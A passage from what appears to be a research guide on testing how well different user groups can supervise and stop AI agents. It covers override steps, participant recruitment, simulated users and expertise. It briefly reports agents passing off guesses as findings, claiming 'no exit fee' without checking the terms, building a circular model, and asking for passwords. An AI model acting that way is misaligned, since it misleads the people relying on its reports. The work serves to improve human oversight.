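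In the first study, participants ran three live tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts at this task, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. When shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. When shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The study used different tasks for each type of summary, so the tasks may explain some of the gap.

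For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full trace, linked each item to the evidence for it, and compared this new display with the existing one. Each participant judged two right answers and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Existing display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
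| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people found errors faster and were more confident, but they were barely more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly instead of 35. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from right answers, of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. So the new display didn't help people catch more wrong answers, and it made those who missed one more confident. The time saving is also uncertain, because with 12 participants its confidence interval includes no effect.

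d′ is also unstable in a small study. A rate of zero has no z value, so statisticians usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. With that correction, two judgements raise d′ here from about 1.4 to 2.2. Participants in this study were also asked "Is this result correct?", so they knew to look for errors and probably caught more than they would have at home.

### Time, effect, recovery and workload

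Testers need three timestamps to measure the time margin: when the information becomes available to the person being tested, when they press stop, and when the action takes effect. For a screen-reader user, the information becomes available when the software reads out the fee. The person needs the time between the first two timestamps to respond, and their margin is the time between the last two.

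People who never press stop have no stopping time to record. Leaving them out can make a slow group look fast, because only its quickest members remain. A replay helps because it can keep running past the moment when the contract would have gone through, which lets researchers record late stops. Someone who presses stop at 34 seconds when the limit was 20 has a margin of −14 seconds. The share of people with a negative margin is more useful than the average margin, which a few very quick people can raise.

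Whether the stop took effect is a fact about the account, so researchers should check it there and not in the chat window.

Recovery covers whether the person discovers a failure that got through, how long that takes, and how much they can put right. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Asking for confirmation at intermediate points, and not just at the end, cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. For the energy contract, a recovery test could show the participant the first bill and check whether they find the fee and cancel within the cooling-off period.

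Workload is the effort that supervision takes. People can rate their mental demand, time pressure, frustration and the like on the NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire. Researchers should also count the prompts and measure the total time, including any time spent on settings. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for what the agent could do, and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. Including the time spent writing the rules, their total was 129 seconds against 142, a difference that could be chance. They also blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then approved the actions when prompted. Even so, participants reported high control under every design. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, which makes comparisons with the other participants less reliable.

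Clicks and eye movements are hard to interpret on their own. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people could stay busy with generic checks that had no chance of revealing the defect, while someone who sits still may be reading carefully.

### Multiplying the five steps

The researchers need the success rate at each step of the override to decide what to repair. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, likewise divides effective oversight into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over it and timely intervention. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for the lack of another, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each step.

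Here are invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people who differ only in noticing and in acting in time:

| Step | Group A | People remaining | Group B | People remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal reaches them | 0.95 | 950 | 0.95 | 950 |
| They notice it | 0.6 | 570 | 0.4 | 380 |
| They understand it | 0.8 | 456 | 0.8 | 304 |
| They act in time | 0.9 | 410 | 0.5 | 152 |
| The system obeys | 0.95 | 390 | 0.95 | 144 |

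Group A's chance of a successful override is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 39%. Group B's is about 14%. Making the fee as noticeable to Group B as it is to Group A would raise that to 22%, while giving Group B enough time to act as reliably as Group A would raise it to 26%. If the company can make only one change at first, it should give Group B more time.

Each rate has to be conditional on the earlier steps, counting only the people who completed them. In Group A, 456 people understood the fee, which is 80% of the 570 who noticed it but 46% of all 1,000. Multiplying the shares of all 1,000 would give 0.95 × 0.57 × 0.456 × 0.41 × 0.39, or about 4%, because everyone who missed the signal would be counted as a failure again at every later step.

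Measuring the steps in separate studies can cause a subtler error. A comprehension quiz that shows everyone the fee includes people who would never have noticed it on their own. If those people are also worse at understanding it, the quiz will underestimate how often people who notice the fee understand it. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If only the most alert 40% of Group B notice the fee, and they understand it as well as Group A does, the rest of Group B might still understand it less well.

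### Exposure to failures

The way people supervise an agent can change how often it does something wrong. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants use computer-use agents on the live web under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person had to stay involved.

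Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that remained. The study could have missed a modest improvement in correction, because it had 48 participants and used live agents whose failures varied. No strategy was rated best on every subjective measure. Participants' accounts suggested that, besides having the controls, they had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. The drop in problematic actions is important, and a test that relied entirely on planted failures would miss it, because a planted failure appears however good the plan is.

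The two effects combine in a simple formula:

harm per task = P(failure) × [1 − P(override)]

Suppose the agent goes wrong in 20 tasks out of 100 and users override it in 39% of those, so about 12 failures get through. If plan review halves the number of failures, about 6 get through, even though users are no better at stopping them. But a group that finds the plan hard to read or edit may not get this benefit and would still face about 20 failures. Researchers need some live sessions with every user group, as well as the replays, to find out whether plan review helps each one.

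## Choosing participants, and whether simulated users can replace them

A company testing the energy agent can define its user groups by going through the five steps of an override and asking who is likely to fail at each. This works better than recruiting by quotas for sex, age and region, because a sample that matches the census might still include nobody who uses a screen reader or shares a phone.

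| Step | What could go wrong | Whom to recruit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signal reaches them | The prompt goes to a phone that is off, shared or out of data | People who share a device or ration mobile data, people whose relative set up the account |
| They notice it | The fee is outside the part of the prompt they see or hear | Screen-reader and magnifier users, parents minding children |
| They understand it | "Early termination charge" means nothing to them | People reading in a second language, people new to agents |
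| They act in time | Finding and pressing stop takes too long, or they wait for permission | People who operate a device with a single switch, people who leave contracts to a partner |
| The system obeys | The stop command never arrives | People with slow connections, people who use voice control |

The British government's *Finding participants for user research* makes many of the same points. It asks researchers to include people who are disabled or use assistive technology (equipment or software that helps disabled people operate a device), people with limited digital skills or poor literacy, and people who may need help. It also says participants must be actual or likely users. A test of an agent for warehouse managers therefore needs disabled warehouse managers, who are harder to find than disabled people in general.

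The table leaves out age. Older people are more likely to have poor eyesight or be new to agents, but a 70-year-old retired programmer with good glasses would fill an "over 65" quota without testing the effect of either. Researchers should still record age and other demographics, because their list of likely failures may be incomplete.

### People who belong to several groups

One participant might be a 68-year-old woman who uses a magnifier, reads English as a second language and has an agent that her son set up. If she approves the energy contract, researchers can't tell which of these facts mattered. If she stops it, the company may be tempted to count the test as passed for three of the groups she belongs to. That would be weak evidence, because if half of all magnifier users would miss the fee, a single one would still have a 50% chance of catching it. W3C (2009), which sets web standards,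 cautioned in draft guidance that a disabled person doesn't necessarily know how others with the same disability use the web.

People with the same disability also differ in their experience with technology. According to *User participation in digital accessibility evaluations*, W3C's accessibility group recommends choosing participants who differ in both disability and experience. For the energy agent, this means recruiting some people who use a magnifier but read English easily, some who see well but read English with difficulty, and some who use a magnifier and read English with difficulty. The first two groups help show what causes a failure, and the third shows whether the two difficulties make each other worse.

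People who meet several criteria at once are hard to find. *Experiencing digital accessibility first hand* (2016) describes a test of Britain's online passport renewal that needed people with low digital skills, a mobility impairment and a passport about to expire. The outside recruiters struggled to find them, and the researchers went to the homes of those the recruiters did find.

### Recruitment

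The quickest source of participants is an online panel such as Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. It leaves out anyone who can't or won't do online work. Panel members are paid to read instructions and use unfamiliar screens, so they probably find a stop button faster than the public would, and they may also click through prompts faster. Panels also have too few people from some groups. *Lost in Simulation* wanted about 40 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over but found only 22. In Nigeria, where Prolific was barely available, the researchers asked participants to recruit others, which tends to produce a sample of friends.

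A recruitment brief can exclude people with low digital skills before anyone speaks to them. *Including users with low digital skills in user research* (2014), by the UK's Government Digital Service, found that standard briefs asked for people who were "confident and experienced using the internet". It adds that self-ratings don't work well either, because people with low confidence often have better skills than they think. Asking what someone did online last week is more reliable. Palfery (2016), in *Rollercoaster recruitment ride*, reports that government teams repeatedly struggled to recruit people who need help with digital services. Libraries, advice centres and language classes are sensible places to recruit, though people who go there already have some help.

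Briefs that ask for users of assistive technology also miss disabled people who don't use any. *Making user recruitment and research more accessible*, by the recruitment agency People for Research, quotes Suzanne, who has found going online much harder since a stroke but hadn't known that accessibility software existed. A test that leaves out people like Suzanne will overestimate how well disabled users cope, because everyone in it has already found a tool that helps.

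Disability organisations can reach people whom panels miss. AbilityNet's *Accessibility User Testing and Inclusive User Research* offers companies access to more than 350 disabled participants, and *Unlocking accessibility* (2025) describes how Registers of Scotland, a public body, works with its own testing community. Regular testers are probably more skilled than average, so recruiting first-time testers from local groups is also worthwhile. CivicActions' *Include people with disabilities* recommends running automated and basic manual checks first and fixing the problems they find, so that disabled participants don't spend sessions on faults those checks can catch, such as unlabelled buttons.

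Some teams use stand-ins for disabled users, such as a sighted colleague in a blindfold. This makes disabled users look less capable than they are, because a beginner with a screen reader is far slower than someone who uses one every day. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research in which such exercises lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Even studies that recruit disabled people often combine several groups in one small sample, as *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* found, so their averages don't describe any of those groups.

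Participants should use their own devices wherever possible. On a laboratory computer, a screen-reader user loses their usual speech speed and shortcuts, so they will look slower than they are at home. The government's *User research* guidance expects participants to bring their assistive technology, and suggests asking how a participant's condition affects their use of technology if this isn't clear.

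Interpreters can translate the consent form, the instructions and the debrief, but they should not translate or explain the approval prompt. An interpreter who explains "early termination charge" has carried out the third step for the participant, and the test will overestimate how many people understand the fee. But if a participant always asks a daughter to read such messages, the daughter should take part too, and the researchers should record the result for the pair.

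### Pay, consent and privacy

A flat fee pays slow participants less per hour. If a session pays £10 and takes one person 40 minutes and another 80, the first earns £15 an hour and the second £7.50. The second has more reason to drop out, and if slower people leave, their group will look faster than it is. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paid participants £12 an hour. *Lost in Simulation* paid the same amount in every country. Researchers should also pay for travel, setting up equipment and any interpreter or companion.

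Participants need to be able to read what they are consenting to. The NHS's *User research* guidance recommends sending forms well before the session in an accessible Word document, so that nobody needs a paper copy to take part. If a relative or employer suggested a participant, the researcher should ask for consent in private. An employer shouldn't learn who refused or who missed the planted failure.

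Health information has extra legal protection in Britain and the EU, and researchers can avoid collecting most of it. They need to know that someone uses a screen reader, but rarely why. They should store names apart from results and avoid publishing rows that describe one person, since a participant's colleagues may recognise them from "switch user, 50s, Leeds". Recordings from a participant's own device can capture private messages, including any the screen reader speaks aloud, so the recording should cover only the test. Later uses of the data may need new consent, which Kirk and colleagues asked for before linking people's answers to profiles from two years earlier.

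### Simulated customers

All this is slow and expensive, so many tests of agents use simulated users instead. A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a human user. It is always available, and a prompt can tell it to play a person of any age, country or disability.

*Lost in Simulation* (January 2026) tested whether this works. Its tasks came from tau-Bench, where a customer asks a shop's agent to exchange a keyboard, for example, or change an order. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly right and the customer gets all the information they asked for. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than today's. GPT-4o also played the customer in five runs of each task, and the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of those runs succeeded, from none to all five. They then chose three tasks from each level and gave each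 human participant four of the 18.

They measured how far the simulation was from reality with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. A perfect simulation scores 0. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded with 0% of simulated users but 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users, its success rate with people was 39.0%, a gap of 21 points. The average gap over all six levels was 15.1 points.

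| Group | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

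The agent succeeded less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation predicted their results less accurately. The difference in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers of this dialect were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The study found no statistically significant difference between countries, but with about 40 people in each group, it could have missed a modest one.

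Age mattered in only one dialect group. Success fell from 41.0% among the youngest speakers of African American Vernacular English to 33.4% among those over 55, but rose slightly with age among speakers of Standard American English. A study that filled a quota of "older Americans" without regard to dialect would have averaged the two groups together.

A poor simulation can also look good on average. The agent succeeded with 50.0% of simulated users and 50.6% of Standard American English speakers. But the calibration error for that group was 11.7, because the simulated success rates were too low at some levels and too high at others.

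Part of the error comes from the method. A task with a true success rate of one in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs and being placed in the "0%" level, so even a perfect simulator would show some error. This can't explain why the error was so much larger for one dialect, since every group was compared with the same simulated results.

Telling the model whom to imitate didn't reliably help. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and home city lowered the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city raised the error for Kenya by 8.6 points.

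Simulated users could also lead a company to fix the wrong problem. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 49% of the failures with simulated users but 24% of those with people. They traced most of the failures with people to the user, often because of ambiguity or misunderstanding.

A larger experiment found the same kind of problem with a newer agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tau-Bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at once and complained less than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

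### Simulated patients

A medical study comes closer to supervision, because its participants had to judge what a language model told them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised trial, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems. They chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search.

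The researchers also gave the problems directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, so many participants had the right answer on the screen and didn't use it.

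Simulated patients did better than people and failed on different problems. If their scores had predicted people's scores perfectly, a line fitted through the two sets would have had a slope of 1. For choosing the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions they were about zero, so the simulated patients' failures did not help predict which problems people would get wrong. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and problem, they chose the level of care correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

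Newer models would probably score higher, as the researchers expect, but it is unclear whether they would help people more. The trial's sample matched the British population on demographics, but all participants came from Prolific and spoke English. People outside that pool could well have found the task harder.

### Simulated supervisors

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to simulating an override in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 20 people using a web agent in 400 sessions, then trained models to predict at each step whether the person would step in. They wanted an agent that asks for help at better moments, but a simulated supervisor would also need to predict when a person would step in.

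People stepped in at about 15% of the steps in the test data, so a model that always predicts no intervention is right 85.3% of the time, the same as the best trained model. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it penalises both missed interventions and false predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the best untrained model and 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step. It predicted the timing of interventions better than the every-step rule did, but still not reliably.

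The researchers also left out the "hands-off" users, who let the agent work and almost never stepped in, because there was nothing to predict. This made sense for their purpose, but these users are the most important ones to study in a safety test.

Simulated users can also have biases that people lack. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries compare four AI assistants, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each person's "twin", using that person's profile. The twins' overall ranking of the assistants matched people's. But the twins picked the assistant listed first in their input as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time, while people picked all four positions about equally often. A simulated user with this bias might approve a contract because "Approve" is listed before "Decline".

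A more basic difficulty is that a simulated user usually receives the approval prompt as text, so the prompt always reaches it and is never in small grey type. It also doesn't have to press a button with a tremor or worry about what a husband will say. Its success is therefore little evidence of how people would manage four of the five steps. For the third step, its understanding comes from training on far more contracts than any family has read.

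### Better simulators

Simulators improved in 2026, mainly because researchers trained them on real people's messages instead of prompting a helpful assistant to play the user. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator when a judge couldn't tell its messages from the real user's. The resulting simulator beat earlier methods in chat and forum discussions. The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also rate the assistant, and their ratings match human judgements more closely than prompted models' ratings do.

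Training an assistant with a better user simulator can benefit real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a role-playing simulator and another with a simulator that had learned from real conversations. In a study with 283 people, the second assistant beat the original assistant 58% of the time. The first beat it 51% of the time, which could be chance.

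It is still hard to tell whether a simulator is good enough. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, such as changing their goal or telling them to approve broken work, and checked whether existing quality scores dropped. The four sets of scores they tested detected at most six of the ten changes. Some scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work, so an evaluator who relied on them could pick a simulator that approves everything.

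The researchers' own scores detected all ten changes. But when only half of a simulated population approved broken work, the researchers' population-level scores did no better than chance at distinguishing that population from an unaltered one. This matters for user groups because a test with varied participants is meant to find a minority that approves everything. None of the six simulators they compared did best on all three criteria: ranking agents correctly, matching people as a population and matching each individual.

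Training simulated users on more real conversations may close some of these gaps. It will help less where those conversations don't include the relevant people. Chat logs also record only what people typed, so they don't show when someone never heard a warning.

### Where simulated users help

Simulated users are useful before human participants arrive. Researchers can have them run the energy task hundreds of times overnight, then look for runs where the agent crashes, the planted fee fails to appear or the instructions contradict each other. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve an experiment before people take part. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) forecasts how much workload a design will cause, and is likewise intended for refining designs, not for replacing user studies.

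Simulated users' failures are more informative than their successes. If a model that reads every word can't find the exit fee, the fee is probably missing or badly worded, and people are unlikely to do better. Finding the fee shows only that it is in the text, and people may still miss it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks. For approval prompts, a company could use simulators to narrow twenty designs to three, then test those three with every user group. It should first check the simulator against completed human sessions. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) does this by replaying human sessions to see whether the same successes and failures appear.

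Simulated users can't establish what share of a group would stop the contract, or whether one group is less safe than another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites evidence that simulated averages can resemble human ones even when the patterns in subgroups differ. If 500 simulated magnifier users all refuse the £400 fee, the company still needs to run the test with people who use magnifiers, however many more simulations it runs.

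## Technical knowledge and experience with agents

A company that wants "experienced users" to test the energy agent could recruit a programmer, someone who used to work for an energy supplier, or someone who has used agents every day for a year. They know different things, so they would catch different mistakes.

| Knowledge of | A mistake it helps reveal | What the person knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
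| Computers | The chat window shows that the agent has stopped, but its browser is still submitting the form | The chat and the browser run separately |
| The task's subject | The £165 a month assumes that the family uses less energy than it does | A monthly payment is an estimate, and the price per unit decides the real cost |
| How agents fail | The agent reports "no exit fee" but never opened the page of terms | Agents sometimes fill a gap with a guess and present it as a finding |

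A screening question such as "How good are you with technology?" mixes all three. None of them is enough for a person to stop the £400 contract. The person needs to know a little about energy contracts and also that the family is about to move, which isn't a matter of expertise.

### What experts catch

Coding experiments can't easily separate knowledge of computers from knowledge of the subject, because in programming they are nearly the same thing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates them better, because many people now use Claude Code for other kinds of work. It covers about 400,000 sessions, and a model rated how well the user knew the task in each. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

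In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Knowledge of the task made more difference. Across all sessions, novices had verified success 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher 28–33%. But the model rated users' expertise partly on whether they corrected the agent, so we can't conclude from this data that experts correct it more often. Successful sessions also may not have contained any errors to catch.

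Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to supervision in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would invent a "leaver" label from certain columns and then predict it from the same columns, which made its accuracy of 90% or more meaningless.

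Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. No data science novice realised that their model was circular, but two experts did. Experts also scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices, though three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result, so they could not use their expertise to check it.

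Looking also took time, and participants with a good understanding finished 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. A test that pays people for finishing would therefore discourage the behaviour it is meant to measure.

People don't seem to learn how agents fail just by using them a lot. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and catching silent defects in code. Feedback may help more. After three of the six tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. If feedback was the main cause, though, people would learn slowly from ordinary use, because they rarely find out about the silent errors they missed. For example, the family might get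 its £400 bill half a year later and blame the supplier.

### First-time users

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try the agents Manus and Operator (which OpenAI later merged into ChatGPT agent). None had used an agent before, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each person tried two of three tasks (planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal development), with 20 minutes for each.

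The researchers identified five barriers:

1. The agents' abilities didn't match what people expected. Operator asked one participant to "take over" its browser, meaning only that they should sign in to Google Slides. The participant thought it was handing back the whole job.
2. The agents presumed trust before earning it, for example by asking for account passwords.
3. They didn't adapt to how people wanted to work. Some participants wanted to shape every slide, others wanted only the finished deck, and two wished for a pause or stop button.
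4. They produced too much text, too fast. One participant couldn't tell whether "clicking element" in Manus's log was jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong.
5. They didn't recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it couldn't control.

Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error. Many of those using Operator didn't notice, because it usually froze without an error message, and some blamed their own computer or their own ignorance. This is a serious problem for supervision, because people who have never seen an agent work normally have nothing to compare a malfunction with, and they have no reason to press stop if they blame themselves.

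Participants still liked the agents. They gave Manus 90.6 out of 100 for usability on the slide task, even though hardly any of them were ready to present the slides it made. They were well educated and used to chatbots, so the wider public would probably struggle more. Today's agents are also much better than those of 2025, and the study had no long-term users for comparison. The study is most useful as a list of things to look for when a first-time user fails a test.

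### How supervision changes with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and long-term users of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

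Anthropic's explanation is that people find a better strategy than approving each action, which is to let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this explanation some support. But interruptions don't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had got what they needed.

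The interruption rate per turn can also rise because turns contain more actions, without users becoming more watchful. Anthropic's study of expertise found that a typical prompt led to about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. If every user had a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt about 5% of the shorter turns (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 11% of the longer ones (1 − 0.99¹²). This is only suggestive, because expertise is not the same as length of use, but interruptions per action or per minute would be easier to interpret.

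A less flattering explanation for the increase in automatic approval is habit. People may turn off the prompts because they are tired of them, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the increase may just come from users discovering that they can change this.

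Alternatively, the users who reach 750 sessions may differ from new users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, including weekends, so they are not typical customers. For example, suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second are still there at 750 sessions, the automatic approval rate has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

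All three explanations are probably partly true, but we can't tell from the usage data how much each contributes. The data also don't show how many mistakes the agent made, so we can't tell whether long-term users catch a larger share. The case for a better strategy is strongest in programming, as Anthropic acknowledges, where people can run the code to see whether it works, but a family can't test an energy contract this way.

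### Permissions, prompts and plans

Many experienced users decide in advance to let an agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. It also found that 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

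Some of these rules are much broader than they look. Of these, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Users need to know about computers to see that "allow Python" permits more than the use of one tool. The energy agent could have a similar problem if a user allowed it to "fill in forms", since signing a contract is also filling in a form.

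When Claude Code asked for approval, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Most single actions are probably safe, routine commands that users should approve, and rejecting a plan may be an ordinary way to ask for changes, so these rates don't show that users judge plans better. For example, if 3% of commands and 60% of plans needed rejecting, users could have caught every bad command but missed a third of the bad plans.

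Still, most people can probably judge an agent's plan better than its individual commands. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which users know more about than the agent does, while a command describes how the agent will do it. Anthropic's study of expertise found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A novice who can't read a shell command can probably still object to a plan that says "delete the old customer records".

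Researchers can test this by planting the same mistake in either the agent's plan or a later prompt. One group of participants would see a plan to "choose the lowest monthly price, whatever the length of the contract". Another would see a sensible plan, followed by a prompt to accept a two-year contract. If beginners catch the mistake in the plan but miss it in the prompt, while former energy workers catch it in both, beginners need to make the decision earlier or see the prompt in plainer terms.

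### Overconfidence

Expertise can make people more confident in a result without improving it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who knew more data science tended to trust agents more. Those who trusted agents more were more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but graders didn't rate that output more highly. These correlations are rough because the study had only 20 participants. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which examined attacks on people using agents, found that domain experts noticed the attacks less often than other users did, and that about 75% of users felt sure they could spot problems.

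Experts may also not realise how much they have left to the agent. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with a coding agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Their accounts would therefore have been a poor guide to who made the decisions. Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the specialists might have resisted a bad option more.

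Feedback doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. Participants in the coding experiment caught more silent defects after seeing their first results, but their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 on tasks where they caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. These ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks, but they can't be used to compare user groups, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others.

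A simple measure for a supervision test is

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of decisions that were correct.

If someone is 90% sure on average and gets 6 decisions out of 10 right, their overconfidence is 30 percentage points. Researchers should calculate it separately for planted failures, because a long run of correct actions by the agent can make a person who approves everything look well calibrated.

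### Testing knowledge and retesting users

Short tasks are a better way to sort participants than asking them to rate themselves. Three would do for the energy agent, at a few minutes each:

- For computers, the participant finds which apps can use an email account and disconnects one.
- For the subject, they work out which contract is cheaper for a household that will move in six months.
- For how agents fail, they read two short records of an agent's work and mark any claim they would check. One record contains a guess presented as a fact and the other is sound, so doubting everything doesn't earn a good score.

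These tasks should come after the supervision test, since a question about exit fees would reveal the planted failure. Participants can also rate their own knowledge, so that researchers can see which groups overestimate it.

The sample should include people who have never used an agent and people who have used this one for months, based on the product's records, not their memory. Within each group, some should know about energy contracts and others not, so researchers can tell which kind of knowledge helped. Long-term users should have their own settings copied to a test account. Someone who has preapproved all household bills under £200 may never see a prompt to approve the contract, and a test with fresh settings would miss this.

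Researchers should then test the first-time users again after, say, six weeks of normal use. The second test should use a different failure of similar difficulty, and half the participants should get each failure first. The comparison should include only people who took both tests, so that cautious users who gave up on the agent don't distort it. Some new users should take only the second test, because people learn what to look for from the first one, especially from the debrief.

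The retest can help show whether people have learned a better strategy or are responding out of habit. If they spend less time on each prompt after six weeks but stop as many planted failures, they have probably learned where to look. If they spend less time and stop fewer, the company should not count on experience to make its users safer.

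## Disability and assistive technology

Experience with an agent doesn't help a user who never receives its question. Most blind people use computers through a screen reader, which turns the screen's contents into speech or braille. People with low vision may use a magnifier, which enlarges one part of the screen and hides the rest. Careful users in either group could still approve the £400 exit fee, because they may learn of it too late or not at all.

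### How a screen reader presents an agent's work

A sighted person can glance at an approval prompt and go straight to the largest number. A screen reader presents one item at a time, in an order that depends on the page's code. Suppose the energy agent finds its two-year contract while a blind user is writing an email. Four things then have to happen:

1. The prompt appears on the screen. The screen reader follows the focus, which is the place where the next keystroke will go. The focus is still in the email, so the user hears nothing yet.
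2. The app makes the prompt audible. It can move the focus there, or it can send a status message, which the screen reader announces without moving the focus.
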